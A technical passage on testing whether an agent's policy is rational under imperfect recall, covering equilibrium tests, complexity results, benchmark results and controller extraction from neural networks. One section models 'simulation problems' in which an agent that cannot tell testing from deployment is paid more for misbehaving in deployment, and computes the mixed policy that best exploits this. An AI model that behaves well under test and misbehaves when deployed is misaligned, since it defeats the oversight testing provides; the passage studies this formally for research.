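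Now suppose the agent can't tell the first choice from the second, so both lie in the same information set. A one-off switch to A still leads to 0, so always-B still passes the CDT test. Under EDT, a switch applies to both visits. The agent therefore compares 1 for B-B with 2 for A-A, and always-B fails the EDT test.

| Verdict on always-B | Two information sets | One information set |
|---|---|---|
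| CDT equilibrium | Yes | Yes |
| EDT equilibrium | Yes | No |
| Ex ante optimal | No | No |

In the single information set, an agent that chooses A with probability $x$ earns $2x^2 + (1-x)^2$. Always choosing B earns 1. Raising $x$ from 0 lowers the payoff at first, and it exceeds 1 only when $x$ is above 2/3. A search that starts from always-B and makes only small adjustments would therefore miss the improvement. The payoff is lowest at $x = 1/3$, where the agent earns 2/3, and that policy also passes the CDT test.

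If the agent had perfect recall, a tester could also check what it would do in situations its policy never reaches. An agent that remembers choosing A first has a separate information set for that situation, and choosing B there is a mistake because it pays 0 instead of 2. Always-B never reaches that information set, so it still passes the equilibrium tests defined above. But a stricter test can require sensible behaviour there too, and once the agent corrects the mistake, choosing A at the start pays 2. The forgetful agent has no such unreached situation to check, because its second information set contains both the point after A and the point after B. A record of its choices doesn't help either, since it shows B followed by B whether or not the agent could tell the two choices apart, and the EDT verdict depends on whether it could.

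## Can a policy be checked when its goal and environment are known?

Testing is easiest when the tester has the complete decision tree, including the chance probabilities, information sets and payoffs, and has the policy as a table of action probabilities. The tester can then calculate whether the policy is rational, but the amount of calculation varies enormously with the standard of rationality. The CDT test takes two passes through the tree, whereas commercial software can fail to prove that a forgetful agent's policy is ex ante optimal on trees of a few tens of thousands of nodes.

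### Expected utility as a polynomial

Each way the problem can end has a payoff and a probability, and the probability is a product of the chance moves and the agent's own action probabilities along the way. Write $u(z)$ for the payoff of ending $z$, $r(z)$ for the product of the chance probabilities on the path to it, and $\mu(a \mid I)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a$ at information set $I$. Then

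$$U(\mu) = \sum_{z} u(z)\, r(z) \prod_{(I,a) \text{ on the path to } z} \mu(a \mid I).$$

The agent's expected utility is a polynomial in the action probabilities, and its degree is at most the largest number of decisions the agent can face in one run. For the absentminded driver, who drives on with probability $p$ and leaves with probability $e$, it is $U = 4pe + p^2$, or $4p - 3p^2$ after substituting $e = 1 - p$. The square appears because the driver can use the same probability twice in one run.

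Without absentmindedness, each product contains at most one probability from any given information set. If behaviour elsewhere is fixed, expected utility is therefore linear in the action probabilities at that set, so some single action there is at least as good as any mixture. An agent without absentmindedness thus never needs to randomise.

Conversely, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) and Tewolde et al. (2023) showed how to turn any polynomial of this kind into a decision problem for a forgetful agent. One example is $2x^2y - 3xyz$, where each variable lies between 0 and 1. Chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks the first, the agent reaches the information set for $x$ twice and the one for $y$ once, and gets 4 if it goes left every time. If chance picks the second, the agent reaches the information sets for $x$, $y$ and $z$ once each, and gets −6 if it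 goes left every time. All other endings give 0. The agent's expected utility is exactly the polynomial, with $x$, $y$ and $z$ as its probabilities of going left at the corresponding information sets. Finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is therefore at least as hard as maximising arbitrary polynomials over such regions, a problem known to be hard.

### The gradient test

The CDT test uses the slopes of this polynomial. The partial derivative of $U$ with respect to the probability of action $a$ at information set $I$ is

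$$\nabla_{I,a} U(\mu) = \sum_{h \in I} P(h \mid \mu)\, U(\mu \mid h, a).$$

For each decision point in $I$, the tester multiplies the probability of getting there by the expected payoff of taking $a$ there once and following the policy afterwards. The test compares the best of these derivatives with the policy's own average:

$$g_I(\mu) = \max_a \nabla_{I,a} U(\mu) - \sum_a \mu(a \mid I)\, \nabla_{I,a} U(\mu).$$

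A policy is a CDT equilibrium if this gap is zero at every information set. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) adds the gaps over all information sets into a single number, the KKT gap. It is named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, whose conditions describe the points of a constrained problem where no small permitted move brings a first-order gain.

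A driver who tosses a coin at each exit has $p = e = 1/2$. The derivative for driving on is $4e + 2p = 3$, and the derivative for leaving is $4p = 2$. Their average, weighted by his probabilities, is 2.5. The gap between the larger derivative and this average is 0.5, so he fails the check. At $p = 2/3$, both derivatives equal 8/3 and the gap is zero.

The driver's regret is only about 0.08, since he earns 1.25 and the best possible payoff is 4/3. The KKT gap is larger, at 0.5, because it extrapolates the current slope all the way to "always drive on", while the curve bends down long before that. If $U$ is concave over the available policies, meaning that it never bends upwards, it never lies above its tangents, so the KKT gap is a valid upper bound on regret. $U$ is concave in the driver's problem but not in many others. For example, the agent that always chose B in the payoff table with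 2 for A-A and 1 for B-B has a gap of zero and a regret of 1.

The test takes time proportional to the size of the tree. Tewolde and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that one pass down the tree gives the probability of reaching each point and one pass back up gives all the expected payoffs.

Checking for an EDT equilibrium is harder. The tester has to maximise a polynomial over all mixtures of the actions at an information set, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that nobody knows an easy way to do this in general. With two actions, the polynomial has only one variable, and a tester can maximise it to any desired accuracy. Without absentmindedness, the gradient test works for both standards.

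### What perfect recall adds

An agent chooses between Stop, worth 1, and Go, which leads to a second choice between Good, worth 2, and Bad, worth 0. The agent forgets nothing. Its policy is to choose Stop, and to choose Bad if it ever reaches the second choice.

With probability $g$ of Go and $q$ of Good, expected utility is $(1-g) + 2gq$, and this agent has $g = q = 0$. At the first choice, the derivative is 1 for Stop and $2q = 0$ for Go. At the second, it is $2g = 0$ for Good and also 0 for Bad. The KKT gap is therefore zero, so the agent passes the gradient test with half the utility it could get. It also passes the EDT test, because no change at a single information set raises its utility. Go is worse than Stop because the agent would then choose Bad, and that mistake doesn't lower its utility as long as it never chooses Go. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that the derivatives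 are always zero at information sets the policy doesn't reach, so the gradient test can't detect mistakes there.

A related problem is that a tester who tolerates small gaps can pass an agent with much larger regret. If the same agent chooses Go one time in a hundred, the gap is 0.01 at the first choice and 0.02 at the second. A tester with a tolerance of 0.05 would pass the agent, although its regret is 1.01. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar tree, in which an agent arrives at a node with small probability $\epsilon$. Changing its action there gains the agent 1 when measured on arrival, but only $\epsilon$ when measured before the start. They prefer the measure taken before the start for AI agents and teams, partly because the measure on arrival divides by the probability of arriving, which can be zero.

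If the agent has perfect recall, the tester can avoid both problems by weighting decision points differently. All points in one information set then share the same sequence of the agent's own earlier actions, so the agent's contribution to the probability of getting there is a common factor. The tester can drop it and weight each point by the chance moves alone, as if the agent had done everything it could to get there. Call the gap with these weights $g^c_I$. Morrill and colleagues prove that, under perfect recall, the regret from an information set on splits into the one-step regret there and the regrets from the information sets that can come next. They work with an agent that plays repeatedly in an environment that may change. For a single policy in a known tree, the same argument, starting from the last decisions and moving back, gives

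$$\max_{\mu'} U(\mu') - U(\mu) \;\leq\; \sum_{I} g^c_I(\mu).$$

If no one-step change helps at any information set, including those the policy never reaches, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the sum of the gaps certifies an upper bound on its regret. The Stop agent has a gap of 0 at the first choice and 2 at the second, so its regret is at most 2. Its actual regret is 1.

This check can also flag an agent that does nothing wrong in practice. If the value of Stop is raised to 3, stopping becomes optimal, but the agent would still choose Bad after Go, and the gap there is still 2. The agent therefore violates Kreps and Wilson's standard of sequential rationality, which requires optimal behaviour at every information set. Morrill and colleagues adopt *observable sequential rationality*, which drops this requirement in situations the policy never reaches. They reason that the agent could never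 have observed those situations, and that its behaviour there could not have affected its return.

The agent that stops for 3 meets the observable standard if it acts well in the situations it reaches. The agent that stops for 1 fails the standard if the tester allows changes to a whole plan, because it reaches the first choice and could earn more from there by playing "Go, then Good". The observable standard is therefore stricter than one-step checks at the reached information sets. Testing it requires either comparing whole plans from each reached point or including the unreached points in the one-step checks.

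Neither the weighting by chance moves nor the bound holds under imperfect recall. Morrill and colleagues use an agent with two actions that chooses twice, knows which choice it is facing, and has forgotten its first action by the second. Matching choices pay +1 and mismatched ones pay −1. An agent that always takes action 1 earns +1, which is the maximum. But if the tester also considers the case where the agent took action 2 first, the agent's second choice earns −1 where it could have earned +1, a shortfall of 2. An agent that always takes action 2 has the same shortfall in the case where it took action 1 first. The agent can reduce its largest shortfall to 1 by tossing a coin at the second choice, but no policy reduces it to zero, so a test that required zero shortfall would reject every policy, including the best ones.

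### Finding a good policy and checking a given one

If the agent has perfect recall, the tester can also skip the one-step checks, find an optimal policy, and compare what it earns with what the agent's policy earns. Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that an algorithm can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

Imperfect recall makes this much harder. Consider the question whether any policy reaches a given expected utility. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) list some very small settings in which it is already NP-hard, so that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP:

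- a single information set and a tree of depth 3, with absentmindedness;
- no absentmindedness, two actions per information set and a tree of depth 4;
- no absentmindedness, three actions per information set and a tree of depth 3.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem much easier. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, deciding whether some policy reaches a target or every policy falls short by at least $\epsilon$ is NP-complete, even for a constant $\epsilon$ below 1/8. As far as anyone knows, the exact question is harder. Gimbert and colleagues proved it complete for the *existential theory of the reals*, the class of problems that reduce to whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Part of the difficulty is that the best policy may need irrational probabilities, which can't be written as fractions.

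These results concern finding the best value, but checking whether a given policy is optimal is no easier in general. Suppose the agent can either take a sure payoff $t$ at the start or enter a hard decision problem. Taking $t$ is optimal exactly when no policy in the hard problem earns more than $t$, so to certify that choice, the tester must determine whether any policy does.

Algorithms can still find an optimal policy in polynomial time if everything the agent forgets can be traced back to forgetting its own past actions, a condition called A-loss recall. The corridor agent that forgets which way it pulled the lever meets this condition, but the one that forgets the sign does not.

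Equilibria are easier to find than optimal policies. The relevant complexity classes, PLS (polynomial local search) and its subclass CLS (continuous local search), contain problems that always have a solution, which a search can reach through successive improvements. The search takes discrete steps in PLS and moves through a continuous region in CLS. Computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in both classes have no polynomial-time algorithm. The table shows where the three standards fall for explicit trees. With "fine" precision, the tolerance may be exponentially small in the size of the tree, and with "coarse" precision, it shrinks only polynomially.

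| Standard | Checking a given policy | Finding a policy that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal, perfect recall | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Ex ante optimal, imperfect recall | As hard as the question whether a policy can reach a target value | NP-hard, even approximately |
| EDT equilibrium | No easy method known in general | Fine precision: PLS-complete if the number of actions per information set is bounded. Coarse precision: polynomial time under the same condition |
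| CDT equilibrium | Time proportional to the tree | Fine precision: CLS-complete. Coarse precision: polynomial time |

Without a bound on the number of actions, no polynomial-time algorithm finds even a coarse EDT equilibrium unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, which few experts expect. The CLS result also depends on the point at which the error is measured. In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues measured it on arrival at an information set, and could place the problem in CLS only with a lower bound on how often a policy visits each information set it reaches. In 2024 they measured it before play starts and no longer needed that bound. They also showed that the hardness does not depend on chance moves, since a forgetful agent's own randomising can replace them all.

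### Environments that do not come as a tree

A tree lists every possible history. An agent with two actions and two possible observations at each step has $4^{40}$, or about $10^{24}$, possible histories after forty steps. A POMDP describes the same environment with a few small tables. A method that is fast relative to the size of the tree can therefore be impractically slow relative to the size of the POMDP.

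Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured difficulty by the size of these tables. For a finite number of steps, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed fraction of the best history-dependent one unless P = PSPACE, where PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the policy may depend only on the current observation, the same is true unless P = NP. The environment is the same in both cases, but the agent's policy is compared with a different set of policies.

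When the process has no fixed end, the problem can become undecidable, meaning that no program answers it correctly in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* for the question of whether a POMDP has a policy that meets a given threshold for total reward, discounted or undiscounted, or for average reward.

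Approximation is also undecidable when the agent does not discount future rewards. With discounting, a tester can still approximate the answer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 95% as much as the one before, everything after step 200 adds at most about 0.0007 to a total that can be as large as 20. The tester can ignore those later steps and solve a large but finite problem.

Limiting the agent's memory can make an undecidable problem decidable. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, studied a designer with a budget of sensors who wants an agent to reach its goal within a given expected cost. In a nine-cell grid with the goal in one corner, two well-placed sensors let the agent get there in 2.25 steps on average, as fast as if it could see its exact position. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a suitable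 choice of sensors exists. The problem becomes NP-complete if the agent has no memory and must choose a fixed action for each observation, and it stays decidable if the memoryless agent may randomise.

Computing the expected discounted reward of one given policy is much easier than any of this. If the policy has a finite number of memory states, the environment's state and the memory state together form a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. Solving a set of linear equations then gives the expected reward. However, the tester needs an explicit table of the policy's memory states, which a neural network doesn't come with.

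### Testing the methods at scale

Until recently, researchers analysed problems with imperfect recall by hand, on examples as small as the absentminded driver problem. In 2026 Tewolde and colleagues published the first benchmark for them, which covers three types of problem with 61 decision trees of between 86 and about 23 million nodes.

In simulation problems, a tester may run an agent in simulation before deploying it, and the agent can't tell simulation from deployment. If it misbehaves in simulation, the run ends and it gets nothing. In the simplest example, the agent earns 10 for misbehaving in deployment and 1 for behaving well. The tester simulates it with probability 4/5 and, if it behaves, simulates it a second time with probability 4/5. Larger versions have several scenarios and several rounds of deployment.

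Subgroup detection problems generalise the blood-donor example. The agent searches a network for suitable candidates and forgets every unsuitable one it has examined, like a Battleship player who remembers the hits and forgets the misses. The random problems have randomly drawn trees, information sets and payoffs, and are used to check whether the other two types are representative.

The first method tried for finding the best policies was Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that proves its answer is globally optimal if it finishes. It finished on 27.9% of the instances, and it failed on simulation problems above roughly 100,000 nodes and on the others above roughly 20,000. On a detection problem of about 1,000 nodes it needed 84 seconds, while ordinary gradient descent reached the same value in 0.13 seconds.

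The other methods look only for CDT equilibria. Gradient descent (strictly ascent, since the agent maximises) moves the action probabilities along the derivatives by a chosen step size, then corrects them so that they add up to 1. AMSGrad is a variant that adapts its steps to past gradients. Regret matching has no step size. At each information set, it keeps a running total for every action of how much that action's derivative has exceeded the policy's average, then plays the actions in proportion to their positive totals. The RM+ version resets negative totals to zero after each round. A run counted as converged when the KKT gap fell to one millionth, and runs were usually stopped after 6,000 rounds or four hours.

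| | Gurobi | Gradient descent | AMSGrad | Regret matching | RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converged (% of instances) | 27.9 | 72.1 | 98.4 | 83.6 | 90.2 |
| Best value of all methods (% of instances) | 36.1 | 44.3 | 60.7 | 70.5 | 70.5 |

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently beats gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. In their experiments it was consistently faster than plain gradient descent, but where both methods converged, the difference was mostly less than tenfold. On a simulation problem with 4 million nodes, RM+, a form of regret matching, took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45. On a random problem with 18 million nodes, RM+ took 24 minutes and gradient descent took more than two and a half hours. AMSGrad, a variant of gradient descent, converged more often than any form of regret matching, but they gave it the best of 27 settings on each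 problem, while regret matching needs no tuning. Regret matching has a clearer advantage in the quality of the policies it finds, and nobody has yet explained why.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that RM+ reaches a KKT gap of $\epsilon$ in a number of rounds that grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, if the running totals start from suitable values. For the usual version, which starts them at zero, their bound with several information sets is weaker, at $1/\epsilon^8$. At the benchmark's tolerance of one millionth, $1/\epsilon^4$ is $10^{24}$, so the guarantee does not explain why most runs finished within 6,000 rounds. Plain regret matching has no such guarantee. Anagnostides and colleagues constructed two-player games with identical payoffs in which it needs exponentially many rounds to get near an equilibrium. Such a game is equivalent to a problem in which one agent chooses twice and forgets its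 first choice.

### What a converged run certifies

A converged run produces a policy and a KKT gap of at most one millionth. Anyone with the tree can recompute the gap without trusting the algorithm that found the policy. A gap this small means that no one-off change of action at any information set would raise expected utility, as calculated before the start, by more than a millionth. It does not bound regret unless the tester can also show that the problem is concave or has a similar property.

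The simplest simulation problem shows the difference. An agent that behaves well with probability $g$ reaches deployment with probability $0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g^2$ and then earns $10 - 9g$ on average. The product of these, its expected payoff, peaks at about 2.43 when $g \approx 0.55$. But the slope at $g = 0$ is −0.2, so an agent that always misbehaves also has a KKT gap of zero, although it earns only 2. Any run that starts with $g$ below about 0.02 ends at $g = 0$. The EDT test would expose the mistake here, because the agent has one information set and two actions, and a tester can examine the whole curve.

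Tewolde and colleagues construct problems where the loss is much larger. In one, an agent chooses a single probability $x$ and receives utility $(x^k - \epsilon)^2/\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, the best policy is $x = 1$, which has utility 8.1. Gradient descent and regret matching both converge to $x = 0$, which has utility 0.1, from any start below 0.79. This happens for about 79% of random starts, and increasing $k$ can bring the share arbitrarily close to 100%. In another problem, with utility $16x^2(1-x)^2$, regret matching overshoots the best policy at $x = 1/2$ and settles at 0 or 1, which are the two worst policies but still have a KKT gap of zero.

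The benchmark problems were easier. In the results selected for the main text, every first-order method found the optimum wherever Gurobi could confirm it, but the full results contain exceptions. On a random problem of about 12,000 nodes, Gurobi took more than an hour to prove an optimum of 1.00, while typical runs of the other methods converged to values between 0.90 and 0.97.

To bound a policy's regret, the tester needs an upper limit on the value of any available policy, and solving the same tree with perfect recall gives one in polynomial time. A single agent never does worse by remembering more, so the forgetful agent's optimum can't exceed this value. In the corridor with the side room that yields 0.9 when the sign points left, an agent that remembers the sign gets 1, so the forgetful agent's policy worth 0.95 has a regret of at most 0.05. The tester gets this certificate without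 searching the forgetful agent's policies. Without the side room, the method is of little use because the bound is still 1 while the forgetful agent can get only 1/2.

Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as the largest possible ratio between these two optima over all nonnegative payoffs, so the bound is always fairly tight in a tree with a low value of recall. But computing the ratio is harder than the NP-complete problems above. It requires finding payoffs for which forgetting is most harmful and showing that no forgetful policy does well with them. Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether the ratio reaches a given threshold is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, the class one level above NP, even without absentmindedness. The corresponding problem for the value of perfect information to an agent that forgets nothing is only NP-complete, because one can compute that agent's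 best policy quickly once the payoffs are fixed. This problem is solvable in polynomial time if no information set has more than a fixed number of decision points.

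## Can the check be run on a neural network?

The tests for a known goal and environment require the policy as a table of action probabilities, with one row for each information set. Training doesn't produce such a table. A recurrent network's memory state is a vector of real numbers, and a language model agent's is the text in its context window. Two histories share an information set only if they produce exactly the same vector or text, and there are far too many possible vectors and texts to list.

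Taken literally, this definition implies that most recurrent networks never forget. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, suspect that even an untrained network sends each history along its own path through the space of vectors. But the network may not use the difference. If the sign in the corridor is recorded only in the eighth decimal place of one number, the agent will probably act at the doors as if it had forgotten the sign. A useful table therefore has to group vectors that lead to the same behaviour.

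Some cases need no grouping. A task of ten steps with two actions and two possible observations at each step has about a million histories, and a tester can run the network on every one and record the result. If the agent sees the full state and keeps no memory, one query per reachable state is enough. The tool COOL-MC works this way, and *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) compares such results with the best probability of success that any policy can achieve. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies exact checking to language models that choose actions from the current state alone. These certificates hold for the network itself, but with memory and forty steps there are far too many histories to check, so the tester has to replace the network with something smaller.

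### Extracting a controller

The usual replacement is a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory nodes. At each step, a table maps the current node and observation to probabilities for the next action and next node.

Choosing the nodes is the hard part. *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) uses a handwritten rule for changing nodes, such as moving to a new node whenever an observation repeats, and takes only the action probabilities from the network. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) takes the nodes from the network. It passes the network's memory through a layer of neurons that can each output only −1, 0 or 1, and treats every combination that occurs as a node. With 32 such neurons there are $3^{32}$ possible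 combinations, or nearly two quadrillion.

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods that need only a record of the network's observations and actions, about a million steps long. Alergia, an existing algorithm, arranges the recorded runs in a tree and merges two points if the network's later behaviour doesn't differ significantly between them. If the network is equivalent to some finite controller, Alergia converges to that controller as the data grows without limit. SIG, the paper's own method, trains a second network to imitate the first using a memory with a set number of nodes. It then runs this second network on every combination of node and observation and records the outputs in a table. SIG isn't guaranteed to converge, but it lets the user choose the size of the controller.

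The next step is to combine the controller with the POMDP into a Markov chain. If the environment is in state $s$, which produces observation $z$, and the controller is in node $n$, the probability of moving to $s'$ and $n'$ is

$$P(s', n' \mid s, n) = \eta(n' \mid n, z) \sum_a \delta(a \mid n, z)\, T(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $\delta$ gives the controller's action probabilities and $\eta$ its node changes. The controller's exact value then follows from the linear equations

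$$V(s,n) = R(s,n) + \sum_{s',n'} P(s',n' \mid s,n)\, V(s',n').$$

The chain also makes the CDT test possible. Each pair of node and observation is an information set, and a run can return to it many times, so an extracted controller is often absentminded.

A small error in extraction can change the value a lot. Suppose the sign in the corridor is right 80% of the time and the network always follows it, earning 0.8. The extracted controller has a node for "left" and a node for "right", but in each of the forty cells it switches to the other node with probability 0.01. At the doors it is in the correct node with probability $(1 + 0.98^{40})/2$, or about 0.72, so its value is only 0.63. Extraction can also make the value too high. If the network sometimes forgets the sign but the table records only the most common change of node, the controller will earn 0.8 and the network will earn less.

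### Bounding what any policy could earn

A regret bound also needs an upper limit on the best achievable value. Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025) compute such limits in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* by assuming the agent receives extra information.

In the simplest example from Krale and colleagues, the environment is in one of two equally likely states, which the agent never observes. The agent can guess the state, earning 1 if it is right, or wait, in which case the state switches with probability 0.2. Each step the agent waits multiplies its reward by 0.95, so the best policy is to guess at once and earn 0.5 on average. If the agent could see the state after waiting, it would earn 0.95. If it saw the state one step late, it could wait once and guess that the state had not changed, earning 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. This value is the *fast informed bound*, the usual starting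 point in current solvers. With a delay of two steps, the bound falls to 0.68 × 0.95², or about 0.61. These three bounds guarantee only that the regret of guessing at once is at most 0.45, 0.26 and 0.11, respectively. Krale and colleagues also have a method that takes more computation but finds the true limit of 0.5.

The bounds can be much looser. In the Tiger problem, an agent chooses between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can listen first for a penalty. The best policy has a value of 19.4, whereas the fast informed bound is 87.2 and the tightest of the new bounds is 40.5. A solver that refines the bounds closes this gap in under a second. On nine larger problems, however, even with the best of three starting bounds, the gap after an hour was 6% to 135% of the value of the best policy found.

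Bounds of this kind are loose in the corridor. An agent that learns the state one or two steps late knows which door is correct long before it gets there, so the bound is 1 (ignoring discounting), while the best possible value is 0.8.

All these limits also assume perfect recall. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses a *finite-memory ceiling*, the best reward a policy can get if it sees only the last $m$ symbols. In the corridor, this ceiling is 1/2 if the window is too short to include the sign. Finding the ceiling in general requires optimising under imperfect recall, so it inherits the hardness of that problem.

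### How far extraction has got

Hudák and colleagues trained recurrent networks on seven POMDPs with up to 520,000 states. Training took about 23 minutes on one processor, and extracting controllers from the networks took another two to eight. They compared the controllers with those of SAYNT, a leading solver that works from the model, and stopped SAYNT after 30 minutes. The figures for the networks and their controllers are averages over the middle half of ten training runs. The last three problems measure the probability of reaching a target, and the others measure total reward.

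| Problem | States | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Alergia controller | SIG controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
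| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The SIG controllers had three memory nodes each, and the Alergia controllers averaged between 4 and 20. These few nodes preserve most of the value, which suggests that the tasks need little memory or that the networks did not learn to use more.

These values are exact, but Hudák and colleagues give no upper bounds, so the comparison with SAYNT can only show that a controller is not optimal. On rocks-16, the comparison shows that the average SIG controller has a regret of at least 11.79. On the drone problem, the SIG controller scores 0.18 higher than SAYNT's, but this does not show how close it is to the best policy. A solver that computes upper bounds for such problems exists, but its implementation could not handle models of this size.

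On the three problems that measure a probability, no controller can score above 1. The regret of the SIG controllers is therefore at most about 0.01 on intercept-16, 0.16 on evade-n17 and 0.42 on the drone problem, and only the intercept-16 bound is a strong certificate.

Extraction works less well when one policy must handle many environments. Hudák and colleagues also trained networks on families of up to 12,000 POMDPs and judged each controller by its worst result in the family. The controllers far outperformed the rival method on the largest problems, scoring −87 against −2,114 on one with moving obstacles. But on another problem, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. When the imitating network kept a continuous memory, it matched the original, so the loss came from compressing the memory into a few nodes.

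### Does the certificate cover the network?

An exact value computed in this way is the controller's value. It applies to the network only if the tester can also bound the difference between the two policies, and small differences add up. If the policies choose different actions with probability 0.001 at each step, they will differ at least once in 600 steps with probability 0.45. With payoffs between 0 and 1, their values could then differ by as much as 0.45. The simplest remedy is to deploy the controller instead of the network.

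A tester can skip extraction and estimate the network's value by running it. Hoeffding's inequality implies that with 2,000 independent runs and payoffs between 0 and 1, the average payoff is within about 0.03 of the true value with 95% confidence. Subtracting this estimate from an upper bound on the best achievable value, and allowing for the sampling error, bounds the network's regret with the same confidence. On intercept-16, where the networks reached the target in nearly every simulated run, that regret is at most about 0.03.

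Sampling is much worse at detecting rare disasters. If an event happens once in 100,000 runs, a sample of 2,000 runs will miss it 98% of the time. The Markov chain includes every such event, but this helps only if the controller behaves like the network in situations that may be missing from the recorded runs.

Other methods examine the network directly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that the most mature tools check one decision at a time, so they cannot detect errors that build up over a run. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) also accounts for the network's memory. For a given observation, its method estimates the share of the agent's possible memory vectors that would lead to an undesired action, such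 as driving into an obstacle. Computing this share exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. The method therefore runs the policy to collect memory vectors that occur in practice, trains a classifier to recognise such vectors, and estimates the share by sampling, with a stated margin of error.

This result concerns the network, but it doesn't bound regret, because the tester must already know which action is bad. Marzari and Marchesini object to extraction because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the size of the memory vector. This objection applies to the method with three-valued neurons. SIG avoids the problem by fixing the number of nodes in advance, but is less accurate as a result.

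### Networks trained to be Bayesian

If a task has a known optimal policy, the tester can compare the network with it directly. Mikulik and colleagues did this in 2020 for meta-trained networks, which are trained on many tasks drawn from a distribution and learn to adapt within each one. In theory, a network fully optimised in this way acts like a Bayesian agent whose prior is the distribution of tasks.

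They used ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting the tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and four bandit tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted twenty steps. For prediction, they measured how far the network's probabilities were from the Bayesian ones. Bandit tasks can have several optimal policies, so for those they measured the difference in average reward between the network and the optimal agent, an estimate of regret. On both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents.

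Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states. They trained a map from one agent's states to the other's, then checked whether the translated states matched and produced the same outputs. Translation from the network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but the reverse sometimes failed. A Bayesian agent that starts out considering all coin biases equally likely is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, and gives heads a probability of 3/5. The network may be in a different state after each sequence. This doesn't make its predictions worse, so an agent that acts optimally can fail the internal test. The test can also be too lenient, since untrained networks did well on part of it simply by storing everything.

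Meta-training does not always get this far. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks, including Tiger problems in which the tiger moves. Standard networks reached the optimal return on most of them but not on the hardest Tiger problem. They also fell short in a bandit with eleven arms, where one of the first ten pays 5, the other nine pay 1, and the eleventh pays 1 or less but reveals which arm pays 5. The networks learned to try the informative arm but did not use the information consistently. Networks with an additional part that learned to predict the next observation and reward solved both tasks. Optimal behaviour on one task therefore does not guarantee it on another, and the comparison is possible only where someone has already worked out the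 optimal policy.

### Rational risk

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a measure that adds up an agent's mistakes. Let $Q^*_h(s,a)$ be the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and acting optimally afterwards in the environment where the agent is deployed. The *expected rational value risk* of a policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps is

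$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a Q^*_h(s_h, a) - Q^*_h(s_h, a_h)\Big],$$

averaged over the states and actions that occur when the agent follows $\pi$.

Qian and colleagues call this a "local and immediate" view of rationality because it judges each action separately. But the sum is exactly the agent's regret if an optimal policy is available to it. Each term is the best value attainable before the action, minus both the reward and the best value attainable after it. The intermediate values cancel, leaving the best possible total reward minus the agent's total reward.

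A developer can't usually compute this for a deployment environment that is still unknown. Qian and colleagues therefore define an empirical version, $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$, as the average loss over $T$ training episodes, and study the difference between the two, the *rational risk gap*. They split it into an extrinsic part, due to changes in the environment between training and deployment, and an intrinsic part, due to imperfect generalisation from the training episodes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

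$$2L_sH\,W_0 + 2H^2L_s(L_p+1)\,W + 2L_\Pi H\sqrt{2\ln|A|} + 4\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_h + 6H^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4H/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

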